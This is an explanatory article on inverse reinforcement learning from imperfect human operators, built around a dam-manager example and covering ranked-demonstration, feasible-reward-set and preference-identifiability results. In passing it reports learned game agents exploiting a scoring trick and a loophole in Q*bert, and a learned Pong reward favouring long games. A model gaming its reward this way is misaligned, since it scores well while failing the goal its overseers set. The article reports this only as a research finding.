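The two probabilistic methods differ in how they value what comes after an action. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One separates from the others at the first junction, while the other two share a road and split later. Bayesian IRL values each turn only by the best route that follows it, so it gives the first route a probability of 50 per cent and the others 25 per cent each. Maximum entropy IRL gives each route a probability of one third.

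Ziebart and colleagues compared the two approaches using GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of each road type and the number of left turns. They trained the models on a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403, giving each model the start and destination of each trip.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
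|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax over best routes, as in Bayesian IRL | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum margin model does not account for random choice, and the two models that do predicted the drivers' routes better. Adding noise at all improved prediction slightly more than choosing the better noise model did. Neither improvement is evidence of whether drivers were making mistakes when they departed from the predicted routes.

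### Was the operator right or wrong?

Econometricians usually attribute the randomness in choices to information missing from the log, which would mean that each choice was right. Machine-learning researchers often treat it as error, so the less likely choices would usually be wrong. For example, Ziebart and colleagues write of "noise and imperfect behavior", and Ramachandran and Amir use a parameter, α, to represent how much to trust the expert.

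A log cannot settle the matter if the reward is unrestricted. Take any set of choice frequencies and let Q(s,a) = σ ln π(a|s). The reward

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ p(s'|s,a) max over b of Q(s',b)

makes this Q the action value of the best policy, so an error-prone operator with this reward would produce exactly the recorded frequencies. The formula of Cao and colleagues finds a reward for the information reading that fits just as well. If the reward has only a few weights, the two readings can fit slightly differently, as they do on the three routes, but the difference is only as trustworthy as the choice of features.

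The two readings lead to opposite advice. The manager in the earlier example holds water in 73.1 per cent of weeks at a price of 10. With σ = 2, this means that holding is better by 2 on average in the manager's own terms. The company is considering a rule that water must stay in the reservoir at this price.

| Reading | The 26.9% of weeks with a release | Effect of the rule, per week |
|---|---|---|
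| Information | The manager saw a good reason, worth 2.3 on average | Loses 0.63 |
| Error | The manager gave up 2 each time | Gains 0.54 |

The company should defer to the manager if the information reading is right and correct the manager if the error reading is right. If it gives the information reading a probability above 46 per cent, it should leave the decision alone. The value correction is 2.63 under both readings, so estimating it more precisely would not show which one is right. For that, the company needs outside evidence, such as the later revenue from each decision or an experiment like Zalando's.

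An intermediate possibility is that the manager could learn more about the options, but only with effort. Rawat and Rust cite a 2015 result by Matějka and McKay, who derive softmax choices from this assumption. Such a manager does make mistakes, but a clearer display of inflow forecasts might help more than a rule.

### Operators with different skill

If several operators share a reward but differ in skill, each can have a noise scale of their own, σ_k. The log-likelihood becomes

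Σ ln [exp(Q(s,a)/σ_k) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ_k)]

where the outer sum runs over all decisions and k is the operator who made each one. One way to maximise it is to alternate, fitting each σ_k with the reward held fixed and then refitting the reward. Without a reward in known units, this gives only the ratios between the scales.

Electricity prices supply the units, as they did for the manager whose σ is 2. Suppose that a trainee's holding share falls from 56.2 to 43.8 per cent when the price rises from 10 to 14. The trainee's log odds drop by 0.5 for a price rise of 4, so σ is 8. The manager and the trainee both act as if a stored unit were worth 12.63, but once σ is known for each, one of the manager's decisions at a price of 10 carries as much information about that value as 13 of the trainee's.

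Calling σ_k a measure of skill assumes that the noise comes from mistakes. A manager who watches the snowpack may respond less to the recorded price than a novice who copies the software. The novice would then get the smaller noise scale, and a learner that gave more weight to operators with smaller σ_k would discount the better-informed manager.

### A habit looks like a preference

Random mistakes tend to average out, but a mistake the operator makes most of the time does not. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) points out that maximum likelihood tends to give high reward to frequent actions even when they are not optimal.

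Suppose a manager cares only about revenue and a stored unit is worth 10. When the price is 14, the manager still holds in 90 per cent of weeks, out of a habit formed when the river was drier, although releasing is worth 4.5 more. With σ = 2, the log odds imply that holding is better by 2 ln 9 = 4.4. The estimated value of a stored unit is then 19.4, and the whole correction of 9.4 is error. More data narrows the 95 per cent confidence interval around this wrong estimate, from 18.0 to 20.7 with 100 decisions to 19.2 to 19.5 with 10,000.

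A learner that acts on this estimate does worse than the manager. It holds whenever the price is 14 and loses 4.5 each time, while the manager holds in only nine out of ten such weeks and loses 4.05 on average.

Separate noise scales do not solve the problem. Suppose three managers have this habit and a fourth, with as many recorded decisions as each of them, usually makes the right choice, holding in only 10 per cent of weeks. The most likely shared reward then favours holding, and the best fit for the fourth manager is an infinite noise scale, so the only manager who usually chooses correctly appears to choose at random.

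Kim and colleagues prove that maximum entropy IRL can fail even when the noise scales are set in advance from known limits on each demonstrator's suboptimality. They construct data sets in which a blend of the demonstrators comes arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour, yet the truly optimal behaviour is still suboptimal by a fixed amount under the estimated reward. They do not show that such data sets are common. Other ways to learn from imperfect operators are to use those limits directly or to rank the demonstrators.

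A reward with few weights can help reveal the manager's habit at 14. If the same water value has to explain the manager's choices at every price, and most of those choices are sensible, the habit will fit badly. With a separate reward for each situation, the habit would fit perfectly and go unnoticed.

### Route preferences in Google Maps

The largest test of these methods used a very flexible reward. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 360 million parameters on 110 million trips. Most of the parameters were separate rewards for individual road segments, and a penalty kept many of them at zero. The model also contained a neural network that used features such as travel time, distance and road surface.

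In Barnes and colleagues' algorithm, a simulated traveller chooses among routes at random for a set number of steps, as in maximum entropy IRL, and then follows the single best route. The algorithm was most accurate with ten steps, which also made training 70 per cent faster than with maximum entropy IRL. They suggest that people may plan this way, weighing nearby options in detail and approximating the rest.

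The gains in route quality, 15.9 per cent for cars and 24.1 per cent for two-wheelers, are relative increases in the share of trips for which the model's best route matched the traveller's route exactly. For cars worldwide, the share rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, compared with a baseline that used travel time plus hand-tuned penalties. In nine test areas, the best version of each method matched these shares of trips:

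| Method | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Maximum margin | 48.5% | 52.3% |
| Bayesian IRL | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Combined method | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Most of the improvement came from learning the reward at all. Allowing for random choice added one to three percentage points over the margin method, and the three noise models were within a point of each other.

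Learning from frequent behaviour corrected an error in the Nottingham map data. The data marked a road as private because of a gate, but the gate was never closed, and travellers drove through. The model therefore gave that segment a large positive reward. If travellers had instead been avoiding a good road out of habit, the model would have learned to avoid it too.

The accuracy measure cannot distinguish these cases, because it counts any match with the driven route as a success, even if the route was poor. If most drivers miss a faster street because its sign is hidden, a model that also leaves it out scores higher than one that recommends it. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some routes may also reflect its earlier recommendations. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops and unusually long trips, but they acknowledge that the model will still learn some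 rewards that do not reflect what travellers really want. Google could test whether the model's routes serve travellers better by offering them to a random group and comparing that group's travel times and satisfaction with everyone else's.

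## Can a learner do better than the operators it watched?

Suppose two managers take turns running a dam. The price is 10 in half the weeks and 14 in the other half. Anna always holds the water and Ben always releases it. The true value of a stored unit is 12.63 next week, which is equivalent to 12 today. The best rule is therefore to hold at 10 and release at 14, which earns 13 a week on average. Anna and Ben each average 12 because each chooses wrongly in half the weeks.

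A learner that copies Anna, Ben or any mixture of the two also earns 12. Given the value of a stored unit, it could work out the better rule. But neither manager responds to the price, so their choices alone don't reveal that value. The learner needs more information, such as a ranking of the behaviour it watched or a limit on how much each manager loses.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

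Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX. Someone ranks a few recorded runs, or demonstrations, from worst to best. A neural network then learns a reward r(s) for each state, so that better runs have higher totals. If R_i and R_j are the totals for runs i and j, the model's probability that j is the better run is

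P(j better than i) = exp(R_j) / [exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)]

Training minimises −Σ ln P over all the ranked pairs. P comes from applying the softmax rule to whole runs instead of single actions, so a run whose total reward is higher by 2 has an 88 per cent probability of being ranked above the other. A reward of zero everywhere would make any behaviour optimal, but it fits a ranking badly because it gives every pair a probability of one half.

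The learner can beat the best run because the network learns what separates good runs from bad ones. If better runs have steadily higher autumn lake levels, the network may give an even higher reward to levels above any that a manager reached. This helps only if higher levels are still better in that range, which they won't be if the lake gets too full.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained programs. They ranked the demonstrations by their true scores, learned a reward from the ranking, and trained a new player on that reward. In the best of three training runs, the new player beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. It scored 221 in Breakout, against 32 for the best demonstration, but 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235.

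A high score did not always mean that the network had learned the right reward. In Q*bert the learned reward predicted true scores poorly, yet the player reached 32,346 points by repeating a trick that no demonstration contained. The best demonstration scored 800. In Pong the network learned to give higher rewards to long games without a clear winner.

The rankings don't have to be perfect. T-REX still worked in a simulated robot task when about 15 per cent of pairs were in the wrong order. Rankings by crowd workers agreed with the true scores on only 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game, but the learner still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Brown and colleagues also got useful rewards by ranking a learner's runs by date, assuming that later runs were better. A company could try this with a trainee's log.

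### Rankings made by adding noise

Ranking runs takes effort, and some are too similar to rank. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) proposed D-REX, which makes its own rankings. It trains a copy of the demonstrator, then makes the copy act at random for different fractions η of the time. It ranks the resulting runs by η, with the least noisy at the top, and fits a reward with the T-REX loss.

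These rankings are right only if noise makes the copy worse. Suppose the copy picks the best of n actions with probability β in every state. With noise, the probability of a worse action is

(1 − β)(1 − η) + η(n − 1)/n

This rises with η only if β exceeds 1/n, so the copy has to choose better than blind guessing. Anna picks the better of two actions half the time, so noise leaves her average earnings at 12. D-REX would still rank her noise-free runs highest, and the reward it learned would always favour holding. Even an operator who does well overall may have a bad habit in one kind of week, and D-REX would tend to reward that habit.

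The same paper gives a condition that guarantees the learner will beat the demonstrator:

J(best) − J(demonstrator) > ε_Φ + 2e/(1 − γ)

J is the expected discounted reward under the true goal, and e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state. ε_Φ is the largest difference between the weighted feature totals of the learned policy and the best one, over all feature weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Anna loses 1 a week, or 20 in total at a discount factor of 0.95. Even if ε_Φ were zero, the guarantee would require the learned reward to be within 0.5 of the true reward in every state. A worse demonstrator is easier to beat, but nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward.

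In tests on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, D-REX beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong. It improved on the best demonstration by 77 per cent with one robot and 418 per cent with the other. In Q*bert it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, pointed out that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. With three levels, the loss is lowest when the middle run's total is exactly halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0, 1 and 100 per cent therefore lead to the same totals as 0, 50 and 100 per cent. In ten simulated tasks, performance actually followed an S-shaped curve as noise increased:

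S(η) = c / [1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))] + y₀

Their method, SSRR, begins with an existing IRL algorithm that produces a rough reward and a copy of the demonstrator. It adds noise to the copy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward, and fits the four numbers c, k, x₀ and y₀ to those scores. It then trains a new reward to make each run's total match the curve, by minimising the average of

[Σ r(s,a) − S(η)]²

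The table shows the true rewards that the learned policies collected on three simulated robots.

| Robot | Average demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,157 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

For both methods, Chen and colleagues learned five rewards and trained the policy on the one that agreed best with the true reward, a choice a real user could not make. They also taught a robot arm a table-tennis stroke from five imperfect demonstrations. The robot succeeded on 75 per cent of its strokes, and its successful returns were 32 per cent faster than the demonstrator's.

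SSRR still relies on the rough reward to determine whether performance is rising or falling, and that reward comes from the imperfect demonstrations. If the rough reward favoured Anna's habit of holding, the smooth curve would preserve the mistake.

Later work has questioned the use of random noise. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, note that the noise's effect depends on whether it occurs in the states that matter, and that it produces only a limited range of bad behaviour. They instead made the runs worse systematically, and the rewards they learned agreed with the true ones at least as well as SSRR's did. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) presents a method that infers different levels of expertise from a mixed set of demonstrations, without assuming that more noise means worse performance. The paper also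 warns that a learner trained on a fixed reward may have trouble in states that the demonstrations never reached.

### Learning from failures

A learner can also use failed runs if someone labels them as failures. Brown and colleagues describe a 2016 method by Shiarlis and colleagues that extends maximum entropy IRL. It looks for a policy that matches the average feature totals of successful runs but not those of failed ones. For a dam, the failed runs might be the years when a town ran short of water. The method requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features.

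An earlier method by Grollman and Billard learns from failures alone, but someone has to sort them into attempts that overshot the goal and attempts that fell short. Syed and Schapire proved that a learner can outperform the demonstrator if it knows whether each feature is good or bad. A dam company often knows this much, since more energy is good and more flooding is bad, but it usually doesn't know how its managers trade one against the other.

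### Adding imperfect experts to an optimal one

The ranking methods produce one reward. Another approach keeps every reward that fits the evidence, called the feasible reward set. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) showed how observing people known to be imperfect, alongside an optimal expert, can narrow this set.

Suppose a third manager, Clara, holds at a price of 10 and releases at 14, and the company knows that she is optimal. If x is what a stored unit is worth today, x must be between 10 and 14. The company also knows that Anna loses at most 1.5 a week on average. She loses 14 − x in half of the weeks, so

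(14 − x)/2 ≤ 1.5, which gives x ≥ 11

The same limit for Ben gives (x − 10)/2 ≤ 1.5, so x is at most 13. Anna's limit shows that holding is better at a price of 10.5, which Clara's choices alone would not show.

Anna's log is useful because she does things that Clara never does, at a limited cost. If she behaved exactly like Clara, her limit would rule out nothing. More generally, let ζ(s,a) be the loss from taking an action that the optimal expert never takes. If an imperfect expert takes this action with probability π(a|s) and loses at most ξ in total, then

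ζ(s,a) ≤ ξ / [n(s) π(a|s)]

where n(s) is the expected discounted number of times the imperfect expert visits state s. An action taken in one visit out of ten therefore has a limit ten times looser than one taken every time. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, no policy can lose more than 20, so a ξ of 20 or more is useless. The narrower set also has a price in data, because the learner must estimate how often the imperfect experts take their rarer actions.

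### Doing without the optimal expert

Few companies can be sure that one of their operators is optimal. Kim and colleagues do not require an optimal operator and use only the declared limits on each operator's losses. If the company correctly declares that Anna and Ben each lose at most 1 a week, Anna's limit gives x ≥ 12 and Ben's gives x ≤ 12, so x must be 12, which is equivalent to 12.63 next week. If V_M values a stored unit at 10, the value correction is 2.63. A learner with this value would hold at 10, release at 14 and earn 13, more than either manager. Ranking the two managers could not have helped here, because they earn the same.

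For the general case, let d_k(s,a) be operator k's occupancy, which is the discounted share of time that the operator spends taking action a in state s. The shares add up to 1, so Σ d_k(s,a) r(s,a) is the operator's average reward. Let ε_k be the declared limit on how far this average falls below the best possible one. A reward r is feasible if some function V satisfies

V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s') for every state s and action a

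(1 − γ)V₀ − Σ d_k(s,a) r(s,a) ≤ ε_k for every operator k

where V₀ is the average of V over the starting states. The first condition makes V at least as high as the best achievable value, so (1 − γ)V₀ is at least the best average reward. The second keeps every operator within the declared limit of it. Both conditions are linear in r and V, so a standard linear-programming solver can search for feasible rewards without solving a new decision problem for each candidate. Kim and colleagues also require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all states and actions, which fixes their scale.

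Each new operator adds a condition, so the feasible set cannot grow. It shrinks exactly when some reward still in the set would make the new operator's loss exceed the declared limit. With limits of 1.5 for Anna and Ben, x is between 11 and 13. Adding Clara with a limit of zero would not narrow this range, because her rule is optimal for every value in it. A poor operator who makes different mistakes can therefore be more informative than a perfect one.

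Many rewards usually remain, including one that is the same everywhere. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that puts the operators' average performance furthest above that of a baseline policy, such as acting at random. They can also require untried actions to be worse by some margin, or add known differences in performance between operators. They cite a 2025 method by Lazzati and Metelli that instead picks a reward from the centre of the feasible set.

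### Two guarantees

Kim and colleagues measure a feasible reward's error by how much the truly optimal policy loses under that reward. They prove two bounds on this loss, both assuming that the declared limits do not exclude the true reward.

The first depends on how close the operators come to optimal behaviour. For any blend of the operators, the loss is at most

Σ |d(s,a) − d*(s,a)| + ε

where d is the blend's occupancy, d* is the optimal policy's and ε is the blend's average declared limit. If the occupancies differ by 0.1 in total and ε is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.15. This guarantee says little about Anna and Ben. An equal blend of the two holds half of the time at both prices, so its total distance from Clara's rule is 1.

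The second guarantee does not need anyone to be nearly optimal. It requires the operators to cover enough different mistakes, so that every seriously wrong reward makes at least one of them look worse than declared. Take a wrong reward under which the optimal policy loses more than δ. The guarantee requires an operator k and a comparison reward for which the optimal policy really is optimal, with two properties:

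- Under the comparison reward, operator k's loss is within δ of the declared limit, ε_k, without exceeding it.
- Changing from the comparison reward to the wrong one raises the optimal policy's return by more than operator k's.

Under the wrong reward, the optimal policy then beats operator k by more than ε_k − δ, and the best policy for that reward beats the optimal policy by more than δ. Operator k therefore falls short of the best policy for that reward by more than ε_k, so the constraint rules the reward out. If every reward that is wrong by more than δ is ruled out this way, the remaining ones are wrong by at most δ.

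Ben's behaviour rules out the wrong value x = 15, which would make Anna's rule the best. At the true value of 12, Ben loses exactly his declared limit of 1. Raising x to 15 increases the return of Clara's rule by 1.5 a week and leaves the return of Ben's rule unchanged, so his loss would exceed the limit.

### Where likelihood and rankings go wrong

Suppose Anna has left three times as many records as Ben. The combined log then shows water held in 75 per cent of weeks at both prices. With σ = 2, maximum entropy IRL estimates that a stored unit will be worth 15.5 next week, so the learner always holds the water, as Anna does. The declared limits still give a value of 12.63 because they depend on each manager's policy, not on the number of records.

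Kim and colleagues' proof that maximum entropy IRL can fail uses a similar imbalance, with one operator who is almost always right and many who are always wrong. The declared limits avoid the error because the good operator's limit is tight and the others' are too loose to exclude anything.

The example for rankings has three actions. For a dam, suppose that holding water is best. One manager always holds, two almost always release, and a fourth always spills water past the turbines. Someone ranks the fourth manager below each of the others but never compares the others with one another. Two comparisons favour releasing and only one favours holding. Because the rewards must add up to 1, the ranking loss gives all the reward to releasing. One comparison ranking the manager who holds above a manager who releases would correct this, so the example is mainly a warning about incomplete rankings.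 The feasible set avoids the error only because someone has stated that the best manager loses nothing.

### Tests in a grid and with a language model

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid where the task is to reach one corner. The grid has 20 portals, each of which carries a traveller who knows about it from one square to another. Each simulated demonstrator knows some of the portals and acts as if the rest did not exist. In one test, each new demonstrator knows one more portal than the last. In the other, each knows a single, different portal. The table shows how much the truly optimal policy loses under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

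| Demonstrators | Number | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Increasingly skilled | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One portal each | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The test with one portal per demonstrator is more informative, because no demonstrator ever gets good at the task. Adding demonstrators hardly improves maximum entropy IRL, while the feasible-set method recovers most of their combined knowledge.

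The language-model test used arithmetic questions that take one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers, then checked whether it scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. It did 63.7 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32.3 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

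The feasible-set method had an advantage in this comparison because its baseline was an answer with "unknown" in place of every tool, which is exactly the mistake the demonstrators made. Choosing a reward that ranks the demonstrators above this baseline therefore gives the learner information about which part of their behaviour to discount. The maximum entropy method did not have this information. The test also involved only scoring answers, so it does not show a language model outperforming its demonstrators.

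### Who declares the limits?

Someone has to specify how much each operator loses, and what the company infers depends heavily on the amounts they choose. The table shows what it would infer from the same two managers under different limits if the model assigns a value of 10 to a stored unit.

| Declared limit for Anna and for Ben | Value of a stored unit next week | Value correction |
|---|---|---|
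| 0.5 | No value fits | – |
| 1 (correct) | 12.63 | 2.63 |
| 1.5 | 11.58 to 13.68 | 1.58 to 3.68 |
| 2 | 10.53 to 14.74 | 0.53 to 4.74 |
| 3 | 9.47 to 15.79 | −0.53 to 5.79 |

A limit that is too large keeps the true value in the set but also keeps more wrong ones. With a limit of 2, the company still learns the right rule for prices of 10 and 14, but with a limit of 3, it can't tell whether the correction is positive.

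A limit that is too small is more dangerous. If both limits are too small, the set may be empty, which shows that something is wrong. But suppose the company believes that Anna, its most senior manager, never makes mistakes, and that Ben loses up to 3 a week. Anna's limit gives x ≥ 14 and Ben's gives x ≤ 15, so the set isn't empty and the company has no sign of a problem. Yet with any value above 14, the learner holds every week and so copies Anna's mistakes.

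Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown, and suggest starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them while watching the learner's performance and how badly the constraints are violated. Without an independent measure of performance, this would not work for Anna and Ben. The information about x comes entirely from the limits, and tightening a shared limit until just before the set becomes empty always gives x = 12, whatever a stored unit is really worth. If it were worth only 9 today, two managers with the same habits would leave the same log, and the learner would wrongly hold at a price of 10.

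The limits also depend on the scale of the reward. A dam company can state a loss in money, but Kim and colleagues' rewards add up to 1 over all states and actions. On that scale, a reward that gives no pair of state and action more than 0.1 satisfies a limit of 0.1 no matter what the operators do. Both experiments used 0.1 for every demonstrator, including in the grid test where their skill varied widely, so they don't show how much a badly chosen limit would matter.

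A company could estimate the limits by asking each manager to run a simulated dam with a stated goal, then comparing the results with the best possible ones. This assumes that the managers make the same mistakes in the simulator as at the real dam. If the company is unsure, it should declare generous limits and accept a range of values, because a range that is too wide can still contain the true values.

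## What if operators err systematically?

A declared limit bounds the loss from an operator's mistakes but doesn't describe what kind of mistakes they are. A manager who occasionally misreads a gauge might lose as much as one who always expects too many droughts, but the second manager's mistakes all lead to holding too much water. An error is systematic if it goes in the same direction whenever the same circumstances recur.

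### Pessimism and preference in the same log

Operators can err systematically in several ways. Some have false beliefs about the system, such as how likely a drought is. Some are short-sighted and give later rewards less weight than they themselves would think right. Some weigh risks wrongly, for instance by treating a rare disaster as if it were common. Others keep a habit after the reason for it has gone.

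Take the manager who acts as if a stored unit of water were worth 12.63 next week, although the model correctly values it at 10, the average of 15 in a dry season and 5 in an equally likely wet one. Let q be the manager's own estimate of the chance of a dry season, and m the extra worth that the manager sees in a full lake. The log then gives

5 + 10q + m = 12.63

Each 10 percentage points of pessimism has the same effect on the manager's choices as 1 unit of preference, so one equation for those choices cannot determine both.

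| Manager's estimate of the chance of a dry season | Extra worth of a full lake | Best action for this manager at a price of 10, given the true odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 2.63 | Hold |
| 65% | 1.13 | Hold |
| 76.3% | 0 | Release |
| 100% | −2.37 | Release |

All four managers leave the same log and have the same value correction of 2.63, but the one who is certain of a drought dislikes full lakes.

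Short-sightedness makes a real preference look weaker than it is, rather than suggesting one that doesn't exist. A manager with correct beliefs and a weekly discount factor of 0.8 would need an extra worth of 5 to produce the same log. An observer who assumed a discount factor of 0.95 would estimate that extra worth at only 2.63.

### Every reward fits every policy

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. They assume the observer knows the person's policy π and the environment perfectly, so more data cannot help. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π.

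They start by showing that every reward R belongs to some planner-reward pair that fits the observed behaviour, because R can be paired with a planner that outputs the observed policy π whatever the reward is. They call this one-line proof trivial, but it means that behaviour can't rule out any reward unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

A learner that assumes nothing cannot even limit the damage. Mindermann and Armstrong show this with a result by Everitt and colleagues, which can be proved as follows. Let M be the largest loss that any policy can suffer under any allowed reward, and suppose that policy π′ suffers it under R. For any policy the learner follows, the loss under R plus the loss under −R is at least M, because the learner could have followed π′ under −R. At least one of the two losses is therefore M/2 or more. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount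 factor of 0.95, M can be as high as 40, so the learner may lose 20.

Watching the manager in new circumstances does not resolve the ambiguity here, though it can for an operator who follows a known rule. The new observations only make the policy longer, and the constant planner can output a longer policy just as easily.

One reply is that nobody decides like the constant planner. A company can check this by asking the manager to maximise energy for a week and seeing whether the releases change. If they do, the constant planner is the wrong model of that manager. The test makes the modest assumption that the company knows the manager's goal for that week.

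Another reply is that the company could ask the manager. If the manager says, "I held because I expected a drought", the company has evidence beyond the action itself. But speaking is also behaviour, and a planner that would produce those words under any reward explains them equally well. The manager's answer helps only if the company assumes that people usually say what they believe and know something about their own reasons. Most companies would accept that assumption, but they can't derive it from the log.

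### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this preference favours a planner that ignores its reward, even though such a planner looks contrived. They measure the complexity of a pair of planner and reward by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair.

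Anyone who has a pair that fits can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes only a short extra piece of program. The policy therefore cannot be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. A few more lines of program then turn the policy into any of three strange pairs:

| Planner | Reward | What a learner with this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the recorded action, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Anything |
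| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the recorded action, 0 for others | Copy the manager |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the recorded action, 0 for others | Avoid whatever the manager did |

All three are therefore close to the minimum complexity, and none of them would help a company improve on its manager.

Choosing the simplest explanation also can't distinguish a sensible reward from its opposite. If a planner p with reward R fits the observed behaviour, then −R fits equally well when paired with a planner that reverses the sign of its reward before applying p. For example, a manager who is good at earning revenue behaves the same as one who hates revenue and is extremely bad at avoiding it. Reversing the sign adds very little code, so the two pairs are about equally complex.

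These results depend on the programming language. A language could have a one-character name for the sensible pair, so Mindermann and Armstrong restrict their claim to languages in which steps such as reversing a sign take little code.

The last step, which Mindermann and Armstrong argue for but do not prove, is that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the strange ones. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it has to capture that an irrelevant number sways people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions, so the policy alone does not determine them.

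This step is the most open to dispute, especially for a single job. A reservoir manager's planner might need only a few numbers, such as a drought estimate and a discount factor. But the strange pairs would still be about as simple, so a company would have to rule them out on grounds other than simplicity. Assuming that the manager does better than chance is enough to reject the reversed reward.

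Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative because they define what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. They don't think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share assumptions of this kind, which a learner could also use.

### Unlimited data and computing power

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In an essay in the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, he imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks how to use them to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it wide open.

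Christiano argues that to do better than the manager, a learner needs a model of the manager's mistakes, so that it knows which parts of the behaviour to discard. Better prediction isn't enough, since a perfect predictor of the manager would hold and release exactly as the manager does. Ordinary machine learning can't produce a model of the mistakes by fitting the data more closely, because the data include both the good and the bad decisions. He thinks that writing down how people depart from their goals is probably no easier than writing down a complete model of their behaviour.

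He makes an exception for narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. He gives driving as an example, but doubts that the approach would work for designing a city or running a company. By this reasoning, it seems better suited to weekly releases from one dam than to deciding how a whole valley should share its water.

The argument is strongest against learning from behaviour alone. Christiano's broader approach already includes asking the user questions, and a person may recognise a mistake that can't be identified from any table of choices. The learner would still need a way to determine when the answers are reliable.

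### Assuming a particular kind of error

One approach is to model the errors people are likely to make and infer them together with the preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) do this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1 and d measured in days, someone prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30, but on day 30 switches to the 100 dollars.

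A naive person does not foresee the switch, while a sophisticated one plans around it. In the study's example, naive Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Sophisticated Beth takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Evans and colleagues put prior probabilities on a person's preferences, beliefs, discounting, foresight and choice noise, then use Bayes' rule to update these from the observed path.

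In one test, a person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers a preference for doughnuts. The full model gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café, because the detour can be explained as a way to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. That result fits the model but doesn't rule out an even split, and the study had no true preference against which to check the model's answer or the participants'.

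The method can still leave several explanations open. When observers did not know whether Alice was well informed, both the model and the human judges rated a false belief (she might not have known that a nearer doughnut shop was open) or a plain preference as a better explanation than temptation. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) studies another source of error, people's limited attention.

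### Learning the error from tasks with known goals

An observer who knows the goal can infer the person's beliefs instead. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that a person follows the softmax rule under an internal model of how actions affect the world. They search for the transition probabilities that make the recorded actions most likely, subject to the soft Bellman equation with the known reward. They then keep these beliefs fixed while inferring the reward in new tasks.

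One known task is not enough to infer what a person believes their actions do, because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain anything the person did. Several tasks with different goals rule out that explanation. Reddy and colleagues can also require that some real action could produce each believed outcome.

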